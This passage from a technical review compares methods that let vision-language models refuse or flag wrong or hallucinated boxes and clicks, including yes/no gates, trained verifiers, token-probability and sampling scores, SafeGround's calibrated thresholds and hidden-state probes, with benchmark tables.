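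The design needs a detector pass and a VLM call for every query, and the true/false version needs one call per candidate. If none of the detector's proposals covers the target, the VLM can't select it, so its best remaining answer is "none", which is an over-refusal. This almost never happens on RefCOCOg, where 300 proposals cover at least 99.8% of the targets, but in *GroundingME* they cover only 79%. The VLM can also reject a good candidate. On a small set of requests that require reasoning, such as "something to cut with", the fine-tuned model answered "none" to 19% of queries whose target was in the image.

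Yang and colleagues retrained CRS on the 2,000 queries that they used for RC-GRPO. Each cell gives the combined score, then N-acc.

| Model | *FineCops-Ref* | gRefCOCO, testA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.4 / 5.3 | 47.2 / 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with CRS | 66.5 / 79.5 | 45.9 / 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.5 / 58.3 | 68.0 / 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with CRS | 65.0 / 83.9 | 46.4 / 87.3 |
| ROD-MLLM | – | 55.4 / 63.7 |

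Judging from the scores on *FineCops-Ref*, CRS lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's P-acc from 73.6 to about 62. RC-GRPO's combined score of 67.4 is slightly higher than CRS's, though CRS would lead if fewer than about 71% of the queries had a target. On gRefCOCO, CRS lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's combined score by more than 21 points, even though the model refused more of the queries whose object was absent. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to worse localisation and false refusals. The format may also contribute, because a model that picks one candidate per query fails every expression with several targets.

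An operator can adjust CRS after training by changing the threshold at which it rejects the candidates, whereas RC-GRPO's factor α takes effect only during training.

### A small verifier on frozen features

Ma and colleagues also trained a verifier, a small network that decides whether to accept a box, while leaving the VLM and the detector unchanged. It has three inputs:

- the VLM's hidden state at the position where its answer would begin, after it has read the image and the bare expression
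- the detector's features for the selected region
- a score for how well the two match, from a second small network that Ma and colleagues trained to select regions

The verifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the software accepts the box if the number is at least 0.3. To check a box that the VLM has written as text, the software first replaces it with the detector proposal that overlaps it most. This replacement hardly affects accuracy on RefCOCOg. The check requires one extra VLM pass and one detector pass. Based on the timings above, these add about 41% to the time for a box, or 23% if several requests share the detector pass.

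The training set contained 16,724 RefCOCOg queries whose object was present in the image and 7,276 borrowed expressions whose object was absent. A verifier trained this way may recognise only the kind of absence it was trained on, and the results on other benchmarks show that this one did.

### Comparing a count with the boxes

Wu and Zhang noticed that VLMs often contradict themselves when they both count and locate the objects that fit an expression. Their Multi-task Consistency Checker (MCC) uses such contradictions as a warning and needs no training:

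1. The model receives the image and the expression and reports how many objects fit.
2. In a separate call, it writes boxes for them.
3. If the count equals the number of boxes, the software accepts the boxes.
4. If the numbers differ, a third call tells the model about the conflict and asks it to look again and write the final boxes.
5. If the third call returns no boxes although the count and the first set of boxes were both above zero, the software restores the first set.

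Wu and Zhang added the last step because a model may reject everything when its prompt mentions a conflict. The method takes two calls per query, and a third when the numbers conflict.

These rules determine which hallucinated boxes the checker can remove. For an absent query, the possible cases include:

| Count | Boxes at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The third call can remove the box |
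| 1 | 1 | The hallucinated box stays, with no further check |
| 2 | 1 | The third call may refuse, but the software then restores the box |
| 1 | 0 | The third call may add a box to a correct refusal |

A wrong-object box usually passes too, because one expected object and one box agree whichever object the box surrounds.

In tests on OpenRef, the effect varied widely between models. The table gives percentages without MCC, then with it.

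| Model | Absent queries refused | Absent ordinal queries refused | F1 on present queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 32.8 → 90.8 | 0.0 → 92.3 | 54.2 → 56.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 73.5 → 93.7 | 22.1 → 95.4 | 35.3 → 34.9 |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 58.0 → 74.6 | 4.1 → 44.6 | 40.7 → 43.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.8 → 60.5 | 48.7 → 14.9 | 40.8 → 48.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 70.6 → 66.8 | 17.4 → 4.1 | 58.9 → 66.9 |

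Four of the five models refused more queries for absent objects overall, and Qwen3-VL-2B improved by 58 points. But InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V refused fewer of these queries when the query contained an ordinal term. This is likely because they counted one matching object where they had correctly written no box, and the third call then produced a box.

GLM-4.6V improved mainly at finding the right number of targets. Its F1 on expressions with several targets rose from 21.1 to 60.0. The increase in Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals is harder to interpret for ordinal terms, because its F1 on ordinal queries whose target is present was only about 12 both before and after. The model may now also refuse many of these queries that it used to answer with a wrong box, which would hardly change F1.

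Wu and Zhang did not compare MCC with a simpler gate that refuses whenever the count is 0. That gate would amount to a yes/no question, and the comparison would show how much the third call contributes.

### The gates compared on borrowed expressions

Ma and colleagues compared several gates on the same queries and the same boxes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used the test split of RefCOCOg and replaced 30% of the queries with expressions from other images. They chose every threshold on the validation split.

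| Gate | P-acc | N-acc | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always answer | 86.6 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Refuse if the model's answer contains no box | 86.6 | 17.4 | 65.8 |
| Yes/no answer | 78.2 | 97.8 | 84.1 |
| Yes-probability with tuned threshold | 85.4 | 92.9 | 87.7 |
| Trained verifier | 85.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Yes/no answer and verifier must both agree | 77.9 | 98.7 | 84.1 |

Without a gate, the system scores zero on the 30% of queries whose object is absent and locates the object in 86.6% of the rest, so its joint accuracy is 0.7 × 86.6 = 60.6%. Using the plain yes/no answer as a gate raises joint accuracy by 23.5 points. This blocks nearly every hallucinated box but also discards about one correct box in ten. Tuning the threshold recovers most of those correct boxes but lets through about 7% of the hallucinated ones.

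The verifier beat the tuned yes-probability by 1.1 points (95% interval 0.9 to 1.4). The gates ranked in the same order with Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring 86.0 for the yes/no answer, 89.1 for the tuned yes-probability and 90.7 for the verifier. The fine-tuned selector from the previous comparison reached 90.2 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, higher than any gate in the table. Like the verifier, it was trained on borrowed expressions.

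The yes/no gate improves joint accuracy only if more than about 8% of queries name an absent object. At 5%, it would score 79.2, compared with 82.3 for always answering. The tuned yes-probability would score 85.8 and the verifier 86.1, so both would still help.

The verifier also does better only at its chosen threshold. Ma and colleagues ranked all queries from safest to riskiest by each gate's score and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. On the validation split, the area was 0.134 for the yes/no score (the difference between "yes" and "no") and 0.148 for the verifier. If a system accepted only the safest half of the boxes, the yes/no score would therefore work better.

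### The same gates on other absent queries

The verifier loses its lead when the absent queries are of another kind. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Measure | Yes/no answer | Tuned yes-probability | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, hardest split | existence judged correctly | 86.4 | 85.9 | 68.6 |
| gRefCOCO, testB | combined score | 51.9 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| RefBench-PRO | joint accuracy | 52.4 | 54.5 | 47.6 |
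| Altered RefCOCOg expressions | absent queries refused | 87.0 | 56.5 | 38.0 |

The 729 altered expressions that Ma and colleagues used come from the set that Li and colleagues released with *GroundingME*. Each has one attribute changed so that nothing in the image fits. On these expressions, the plain yes/no answer does far better than the verifier, and the gap is even wider with Qwen3-VL-8B, at 91.2% against 32.7%. The image still contains an object of the right category, and the verifier mostly accepts the query.

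The threshold that worked on borrowed expressions, −3.58, fails on altered ones. It lets the gate accept a box even when the model assigns "no" a much higher probability than "yes". This prevents some wrong rejections when the object is present, but it also lets through many subtle mismatches. A threshold tuned on obvious mismatches is likely to be too lenient for subtle ones.

RefBench-PRO has 5,000 present queries, which test perception and reasoning, and 1,000 absent ones. The yes/no answer led to refusals on 56.5% of the absent queries, compared with 27.1% for the verifier. But accepting every box the model wrote gave the best joint accuracy, 56.0. Only a sixth of the queries are absent, so a gate that also blocks some correct boxes can improve joint accuracy very little. The gated systems also started at a small disadvantage because they used the nearest detector proposal instead of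 the original box, which lowered P-acc from 66.2 to 61.9 before any gate was applied.

Ma and colleagues tried to close the gap by retraining the verifier with harder negatives, which were queries for absent objects from gRefCOCO. The retrained verifier refused 82.1% of the queries for absent objects in testB, up from 64.6%. But the system also refused many more queries for objects that were present, and the combined score stayed about the same, at 47.5 against 47.9. The new examples made the verifier stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of query apart.

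### Why the verifier does not check the box

The verifier's training labels explain what it learned. Every present query had the label 1, even if the selected region was wrong, and only borrowed expressions had the label 0. Wrong regions also became rare as training went on, and the trained selection network chose one for only about 3% of the present queries in the training set. The verifier could therefore do well by judging whether the expression fits the image, without looking at the region.

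Ma and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the verifier with one input at a time. On the RefCOCOg test split, it separated present from borrowed expressions with an AUROC of 0.994 with all three inputs, 0.995 with only the VLM's hidden state, and 0.931 with only the region. A linear probe on the hidden state did as well as the full verifier, so the detector pass adds nothing to this check.

The number of wrong boxes each gate accepts can also be calculated from the published figures. Ma and colleagues report the share of all queries that each system answered, which is enough to work out the share of present queries it answered. The percentages below are calculated from those figures for the RefCOCOg test split. A "wrong box" here is any box on a present query with an IoU below 0.5, including one that finds the right object but fits it loosely.

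| Gate | Correct boxes accepted | Wrong boxes accepted | Hallucinated boxes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 90% | 75% | 2% |
| Tuned yes-probability | 99% | 95% | 7% |
| Verifier | 99% | 90% | 4% |

The verifier stops 96% of hallucinated boxes but only about 10% of wrong boxes when the queried object is present. A high joint accuracy hides this difference. In the screwdriver example, the verifier would probably stop the arm if the table held no screwdriver, but probably not if the model had boxed the wrench beside a screwdriver.

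The yes/no check filters out a quarter of the wrong boxes, even though the question doesn't mention the box. This is probably because some expressions are hard for the model in both tasks, so it says the object is absent and also fails to locate it.

Ma and colleagues improved the check by training another verifier with the label 1 only if the target was present and the selected region was correct. When both verifiers checked regions from the small selection network, the new one had a joint accuracy of 83.2 on the validation split, against 83.0 for the earlier one. But the area under the risk–coverage curve fell from 0.246 to 0.169, so the new verifier's scores were much better at ranking boxes by whether they were right. Such labels require a record of the system's own mistakes, which borrowed expressions don't provide.

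Ma and colleagues tried to teach the verifier about regions with artificial examples, but this did not work. They paired expressions that described an object in the image with the region of a different object in the same image, and labelled these pairs 0. After this training, the verifier refused 75.4% of borrowed expressions in images that contained an object of the right category, down from 89.5%.

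### When a model answers "no" and still draws a box

When asked whether the object was there, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" for 97.8% of the borrowed expressions in the RefCOCOg test split, but when asked for a box it refused only 17.4%. So for at least 80.4% of these expressions, it answered "no" and still gave a box. The last column of the table gives this minimum for other tests, all from Ma and colleagues.

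| Absent queries | Model | Answered "no" | Wrote no box | Both "no" and a box, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed RefCOCOg expressions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 17.4% | 80.4% |
| Altered RefCOCOg expressions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.0% | 8.6% | 78.4% |
| Altered RefCOCOg expressions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.2% | 14.1% | 77.1% |
| RefBench-PRO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 51.3% |
| *GroundingME* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.4% | 1.0% | 21.4% |
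| *GroundingME* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.9% | 0.0% | 16.9% |

For the altered expressions and *GroundingME*, the prompt allowed the answer `null`, so a ban on refusing cannot explain the gap. For the borrowed expressions, the prompt only asked the model to locate the object and output coordinates, yet Qwen3-VL-8B refused 65.5% of them, far more than Qwen2.5-VL did. It refused only 50.6% when the image contained an object of the right category. The models were probably refusing rather than garbling coordinates, since only 0.03% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers and 0.22% of Qwen3-VL's lacked a readable box when the target was present.

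The model can therefore recognise that the object is missing in most cases where it hallucinates a box for a borrowed expression. A probe on the hidden state before the answer separates present from borrowed expressions almost perfectly, even though the model has read only the image and the expression and no question. But the model may not use this information to write coordinates, and the boxes suggest that it mostly doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar gap in *KnowDR-REC*, so the problem isn't limited to Qwen models.

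A model's yes/no answer about whether an object exists can be less reliable than its box. On *GroundingME*, the yes/no gate reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's P-acc from 24.3 to 11.1 and its total score from 19.4 to 13.3. The model answered "no" for 54% of the objects it had located correctly but for only 22% of the absent ones, so a gate that discarded boxes at random would have done better.

Accuracy fell most for tiny or partly hidden objects, from 26.7 to 6.7. The model answered that three quarters of the objects it had boxed correctly in this group were not there. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern more weakly. The models seem to use different evidence for the two prompts, and each prompt produces its own errors. A model giving a short answer about the whole image may miss a small object that it can find when it has to write coordinates.

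Yang and colleagues describe the base model as lacking an inherent ability to refuse. This is true when it writes boxes, but it can recognise many absent objects when asked yes/no questions. Training may partly teach the model to use this ability when it writes a box, which would help explain why 2,000 queries were enough to raise N-acc so much. A yes/no test of the same model on *FineCops-Ref*, before and after training, could check this. If training mainly connects the two tasks, yes/no accuracy should change little while refusal accuracy rises towards it.

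## Judging a box by token probabilities and repeated answers

A filter that relies on a yes/no question about the object accepts most boxes drawn around the wrong object, because the question does not test where the box is. Two other checks evaluate the box itself. One reads the probabilities that the decoder computed for the coordinate tokens, and the other requests the box several times and measures how much the answers differ. Both produce an error score from the model's outputs alone.

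### The average probability of the coordinate tokens

The usual score is the mean log-probability of the coordinate tokens with its sign reversed:

score = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of coordinate tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. The score is 0 if every token has probability 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

This average ignores place value. Suppose the decoder writes the 12-digit box [320, 288, 640, 576] and assigns a probability of 1 to every digit except those in the left column below. Each of those has a probability of 0.5, with the other 0.5 on a single alternative digit.

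| Doubtful digits | Alternative box | IoU with the written box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of the left edge | 520, 288, 640, 576 | 0.375 | 0.058 |
| Last digit of the left edge | 321, 288, 640, 576 | 0.997 | 0.058 |
| Last digit of every edge | 321, 289, 641, 577 | 0.987 | 0.231 |

An uncertain first digit in a coordinate gets the same score as an uncertain last digit, even though an error in the first digit could cut off more than half of the box. If the last digits of all four coordinates are uncertain, the score is four times as high, but the box would hardly change.

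Tests confirm that the average is a weak signal. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, using 1,200 expressions from the RefCOCOg test split and counting a box as wrong if its IoU was below 0.5. Across six models (two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, one version of InternVL2.5, and LLaVA-1.5-7B), the AUROC ranged from 0.612 to 0.665. Reviewing the 20% of boxes with the highest scores would catch, on average, 31% of the boxes on the wrong object, which the paper defines as an IoU below 0.1. Reviewing a random 20% would catch 20%.

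Almost all the useful information is in the leading digit. On another list of 1,152 items from RefCOCO and RefCOCOg, Cui and colleagues scored boxes by the probability that a given digit would change. Over three Qwen models, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.75 for the hundreds digit and 0.50 to 0.54, which is close to guessing, for the units digit. Averaging over all digits therefore weakens the signal.

A better score accounts for how far each digit can move the box. Cui and colleagues tested a score that resamples the digits 200 times from the most probable alternatives and computes one minus the average IoU between the resulting boxes and the written box. In the example above, the doubtful first digit would give a score of about 0.31 and the doubtful last digit about 0.002. The method needs no extra pass through the model. It raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.782 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 0.715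 to 0.779 on the 7B version, but only from 0.676 to 0.687 on Qwen3-VL-4B.

These results also matter for N3R, Wu and Zhang's refusal measure, which gives partial credit for hallucinated boxes with a low average token probability. If that average mostly reflects uncertainty about the last digits of the coordinates, some of the credit is for uncertainty about a few pixels rather than about the object.

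### Asking for the box again

A model that is unsure where an object is may give a different box when asked again. One way to test this is sampling, in which the decoder picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can produce several answers. The other is to change the image slightly, for example by compressing it, adding noise or padding one side. Padding the left side moves the true box right by the width of the padding, so the software shifts the new box back before comparing it with the original.

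The disagreement between two boxes is 1 − IoU. The boxes 32 pixels apart in the earlier example have an IoU of 0.82, so their disagreement is 0.18. The error score is the average disagreement between the original box and each repeat. Cui and colleagues set the disagreement to 1 if a repeat contains no readable box.

Each repeat requires another full generation. The table gives the AUROC on the 1,152 items for different numbers of repeats, which are drawn at random from a mixture of sampled answers and altered views. The two rows with one pass are for the scores based on token probabilities.

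| Check | Passes | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 1 | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.676 |
| Digits weighted by their effect on the box | 1 | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| One repeat | 2 | 0.700 | 0.721 | 0.680 |
| Three repeats | 4 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| Seven repeats | 8 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.780 |
| Eleven repeats | 12 | 0.842 | 0.847 | – |

A single repeat chosen at random is no better than the mean log-probability, although it doubles the computation. The choice of repeat matters, since padding the image alone reached 0.765 and 0.787 on the two Qwen2.5-VL models. On these models, three repeats do only slightly better than the weighted digits, which need a single pass. The gains become clear at seven repeats and then level off.

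Repeating the request cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Cui and colleagues compared each wrong box with the boxes from seven repeats, which included shifted, compressed and noisy images as well as sampled answers. On the four Qwen models, 21% to 48% of the wrong boxes overlapped the box from every repeat with an IoU of at least 0.5. A rule that accepts a box when all the repeats roughly agree would therefore accept these errors.

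In the screwdriver example, a model that mistakes the wrench for the screwdriver may do so in every view, because compressing or padding the image does not change which object looks most like a screwdriver. Sampling and altered views test whether small changes affect the model's choice, so they do not detect a confident misidentification.

Better models may not solve this. Judging a box by seven repeated answers worked less well on Qwen3-VL-4B than on the older Qwen2.5-VL models, even though Qwen3-VL-4B made fewer errors. Cui and colleagues also cite research on text-only models in which self-consistent errors did not become rarer as models got larger.

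### A benchmark of 27 scores for click points

Agents that operate a computer face a similar problem. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the print dialogue", and writes the two coordinates of a click. The click is correct if it lands inside the box of the right button or icon. A wrong click can delete a file or send a payment, so the software needs a way to decide when not to click.

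In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared 27 error scores on four open models and four sets of screenshots, or 16 combinations. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and two models specialised for screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Accuracy ranged from 15% to 96%. For the scores based on repeated answers, each model gave five sampled clicks, three answers to reworded instructions and three answers to altered images.

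The table groups the scores into families. For each combination, it takes the AUROC of the best score in the family. The means are calculated from the published results.

| Family | Mean over 16 combinations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.830 | 0.762–0.889 |
| Token probabilities combined with sampled clicks | 0.782 | 0.699–0.865 |
| Attention | 0.773 | 0.693–0.846 |
| Token probabilities | 0.754 | 0.664–0.873 |
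| Sampled clicks | 0.729 | 0.505–0.817 |
| Reworded instructions or altered images | 0.678 | 0.570–0.767 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.630 | 0.517–0.719 |

Scores based on hidden states came first in 13 of the 16 combinations. They need access to the model's internals, and they have an advantage because some are small classifiers trained on clicks that people labelled right or wrong. Among the scores that need neither labels nor hidden states, those that combine token probabilities with agreement between samples did best on average. The best score in each family was chosen after the fact, so all the families look somewhat better than they would with a score chosen in advance.

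Sampling was the least predictable family of scores. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult set of high-resolution screenshots of professional software, the best sampling score reached an AUROC of 0.817 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 0.505 for the 72B version, which is no better than guessing, although 55% of the larger model's clicks were wrong. The larger model may have repeated its wrong clicks, but the AUROC alone can't show this, and the compression of the 72B model may also have contributed. Sampling also did poorly on POINTS-GUI-G, the most accurate of the four models, with a best AUROC between 0.614 and 0.676.

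Kumar and colleagues then asked whether a developer can test the scores in one setting and use the best one in another. They ranked the scores in every combination and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.705 over all pairs of combinations. Rankings agreed most when the model stayed the same and only the screenshots changed, reaching 0.969 for POINTS-GUI-G. For different models on the same screenshots, their examples range from 0.69 to 0.87.

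The rankings did not carry over to closed models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were available only through interfaces that don't expose token probabilities or internals, which left eight scores to compare. The rankings for Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an average correlation of 0.08 with those for the closed models, with individual values from −0.76 to 0.88. The closed models' rankings also correlated weakly with each other, averaging 0.127. For instance, agreement between sampled clicks gave an AUROC of 0.782 for Gemini on one set and 0.507 for Claude on another. A developer who switches to a closed model has to compare the scores again on labelled examples from that model.

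The best score also depends on what it is used for. A click just beside a button is usually less harmful than one on the other side of the screen, so Kumar and colleagues also tested how well the scores ranked wrong clicks by distance from the target. The same score was best at both detecting wrong clicks and ranking them by distance in only 2 of the 16 combinations.

They also used labelled examples to draw a disk around each click, large enough that 90% of the disks would contain the centre of the target. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier set, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels for the open models. On ScreenSpot-Pro it was 833 to 1,547 pixels. A disk that large can cover many buttons, so it can be statistically valid but useless for deciding where to click.

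### How SafeGround scores a click

An error score only ranks answers, so software needs a threshold to act on it. SafeGround provides both the score and the threshold. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) tested the method on six models that locate elements in screenshots. It needs only the click coordinates the model writes, so it also works with models whose token probabilities are hidden.

The score comes from the spread of repeated clicks:

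1. The model answers the same request ten times with random sampling. One of these clicks, chosen at random, is the answer to be checked.
2. The software divides the screenshot into a grid of small patches and counts the clicks in each. Dividing the counts by ten gives a density map.
3. It drops every patch whose density is no more than 30% of the highest density, and joins neighbouring patches that remain into regions.
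4. Each region gets a score, the average density of its patches. The regions stand for the elements that the model may have meant.
5. The software computes three measures of uncertainty from these scores and combines them.

The three measures are:

- **Ambiguity** compares the two highest region scores. It is 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁, so it is 1 when the two leading regions are tied. If there is only one region, it is 1 − S₁, but at least 0.1.
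- **Entropy** measures how evenly the scores are spread over all the regions, from 0 to 1.
- **Concentration deficit** is 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the region's share of all region scores.

The combined score is 0.2 × ambiguity + 0.2 × entropy + 0.6 × concentration deficit. These invented patterns of ten clicks show how it behaves, taking the entropy of a single region as 0:

| Clicks | Ambiguity | Entropy | Concentration deficit | Combined |
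|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in one patch | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Six, three and one in separate patches | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| One in each of ten separate patches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In the middle row, the densities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patch with a single click is dropped because its density of 0.1 is below 30% of the highest density, 0.6. The two remaining regions have shares of 2/3 and 1/3.

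On ScreenSpot-Pro, the combined score had a higher AUROC than average token probability on all four models for which Wang and colleagues could compute both. The AUROC rose from 0.698 to 0.753 on Holo1.5-7B, for example, and from 0.611 to 0.634 on GTA1-7B, the weakest result. The method needs sufficiently random sampling. For Holo1.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.806 at a sampling temperature of 1.0 but 0.682 at 0.3, where the decoder nearly always picks the most probable token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be less informative for models whose answers hardly vary.

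### How SafeGround sets the threshold

The user sets the risk level α, the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks among those the system carries out. SafeGround then applies each possible threshold to a calibration set of requests with known targets and counts the clicks the threshold would accept, n, and the wrong ones among them, X.

The observed error rate X/n could be low by luck, so SafeGround uses an upper confidence bound instead. This is the highest true error rate that would give at least a 5% chance of X or fewer errors. If a threshold accepts 30 calibration clicks and all are right, the bound is 9.5%. One error among the 30 raises it to 14.9%. SafeGround picks the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If none qualifies, it reports that the chosen risk level is unattainable.

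A new click goes ahead if its uncertainty is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, it goes to a person or a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro as the stronger model. Alone, Gemini was right on 53.3% of the test items and Holo1.5-7B on 52.4%. Together they reached 58.7% at a risk level of 0.34, the largest gain over Gemini alone. The other models that could meet that risk level reached 53.4% to 55.2% when combined with Gemini.

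A risk level of 0.34, the strictest in this comparison, still allows about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong, and GTA1-7B could not meet any level below 0.46. A valid threshold can show that a weak model does not meet the standard required for approving payments, but it can't make the model safe enough for that task.

A score that predicts errors poorly also forces the system to reject more boxes to stay within a given error limit. For boxes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Cui and colleagues used 200 labelled examples to set thresholds with a limit of 10% wrong boxes. On average, the system accepted 7% of all boxes when it used the mean log-probability and 55% when it used their own detector, which uses the model's hidden states.

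### What the guarantee covers

SafeGround guarantees, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration examples, that the share of wrong clicks among accepted ones will be at most α. This limit applies to accepted clicks overall, not to each click or each kind of request. For example, a system with α = 0.1 could be right on nearly all common requests and wrong on most of the rare ones.

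Wang and colleagues' proof covers a threshold fixed in advance, but their procedure tries every uncertainty value in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of many passes can be higher. In their tests, the average error rate over 100 random splits stayed below the chosen limit for every model. That is encouraging, but the 95% guarantee is about how often individual splits stay within the limit, which an average doesn't show.

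Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order. They choose 41 candidates before looking at any labels, begin with the strictest, and stop at the first one that fails. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe candidate passes its test, and the test limits the probability of that. They allowed a 10% chance of selecting an unsafe threshold, and in simulations the error rate exceeded its limit in 1% to 7% of splits.

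Both procedures require the new requests and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Cui and colleagues calibrated their detector on RefCOCO with an 8% limit on the error rate among accepted boxes, then applied it to Objects365, a different collection of photographs. The guarantee failed for both Qwen2.5-VL models, with the error rate exceeding the limit in 68% of the splits for one and 78% for the other. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it exceeded the limit in only 2% of the splits, so a threshold can sometimes still work on different data. An operator can't tell which case applies without new labels.

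Absent queries would be another change of this kind. Suppose that a system calibrated only on present queries accepts 60% of its boxes, and 8% of the accepted boxes are wrong, within a limit of 10%. In use, one request in five then turns out to name an absent object, and the model writes a box each time:

| Hallucinated boxes accepted | Wrong boxes among all accepted |
|---|---|
| 60% | 26% |
| 30% | 18% |
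| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 10% |

To stay within the limit, the system would have to use the score to reject about 95% of the hallucinated boxes, even though calibration included no errors of this type. If calibration includes queries for absent objects in the same proportion as in actual use, the guarantee holds again, but the system may accept far fewer boxes.

### Evidence on absent targets

Nearly all of these results come from requests whose target is in the image. Every RefCOCO, RefCOCOg and Objects365 item that Cui and colleagues used has a target, and so does every ScreenSpot-Pro item in the SafeGround tests. OSWorld-G, one of the four sets in the benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, was designed to include refusals, but the headline results do not separate absent targets from present ones.

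In one experiment by Cui and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B had to list every object from 80 COCO categories in each of 200 images. It wrote 2,337 boxes, and 61.5% of them were for objects that were not there. The mean log-probability of the coordinates separated these from the real objects with an AUROC of 0.636, about as weakly as it detects wrong boxes on RefCOCOg. A box's position in the list separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.834, because later boxes were more often hallucinated. A robot that queries the model for one object gets only one box, so it can't use list position.

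None of these studies shows how well repeated answers detect hallucinated boxes, or that a stable answer means the object exists. If ten sampled clicks all land on the same wrong button, SafeGround gives them its lowest possible uncertainty, 0.02, and carries out the click. Gemini's prompt allows an empty answer if the element is missing, but Gemini receives only the requests on which the first model's clicks were scattered.

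Whether a model puts a hallucinated box in the same place each time may depend on how the request is wrong. The boxes might scatter if nothing in the image resembles the target. But if the request changes one detail of a true description, the model may choose the original object every time. In *KnowDR-REC*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B put most of its hallucinated boxes on that object. Comparing repeated answers could then miss these subtle mismatches, which a yes/no question also tends to miss.

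Refusals among the repeats could help expose a hallucinated box. Cui and colleagues count a repeat without a box as complete disagreement, so even an occasional refusal would raise the error score. In *GroundingME*, however, only 5.7% of the sampled answers to absent queries were refusals. If these were spread evenly over the queries, about a third of all sets of seven repeats would contain at least one. A direct test would be to sample several answers to the absent queries in *FineCops-Ref* or *GroundingME* and compare their disagreement with that of correct boxes for present queries, separately for each type of mismatch.

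## Reading a wrong box from the model's hidden states

Token probabilities and repeated answers both come from the model's output, but other methods score a box from the model's hidden states. Hidden-state scores were the best at detecting wrong clicks in the benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, and many of them need no second pass.

### Why a hidden state can hold more than the box

Each time the decoder writes a digit, it reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to a single choice. If the state mostly represents the wrench but also partly represents the screwdriver, the decoder may pick the first digit of the wrench's left edge and then choose later digits that fit it. The finished box shows no sign of the screwdriver, but the hidden state before the first digit may still contain information about it.

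Several experiments show that hidden states carry information about the target. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict from an object's image tokens whether the request referred to that object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Without a request in the prompt, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The text came before the image here. If the image comes first, as in many prompts, its tokens cannot encode the later request, so a probe has to read the target from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

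*STAGE* (2026) compares such information with what a model does. It tested agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, with instructions that identified the target only by its relation to other things. A probe on the hidden states followed the target in all 180 test pairs, but the agent's action responded to the target in only 9.4% of them. Part of the probe's success came from the wording, since a version without the image still reached 59%. In the 100 examples that required the image, the action responded in 6%.

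A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe is trained separately and may combine signals in the hidden states that don't affect the answer. This hardly matters for error detection, as long as the probe's output differs between right and wrong boxes.

### Internal confidence for objects

An early method of this kind comes from Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to see which words those states favour. Applied to image tokens, it gives a probability for any object word at every position and layer. The highest of these is the internal confidence of the object:

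c(object) = max over layers l and image positions i of p(object | hidden state at l, i)

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues had the models caption COCO photographs and tested how well internal confidence separated real objects from hallucinated ones. Their baseline was the probability the model assigned to the object's word when writing it. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence |
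|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

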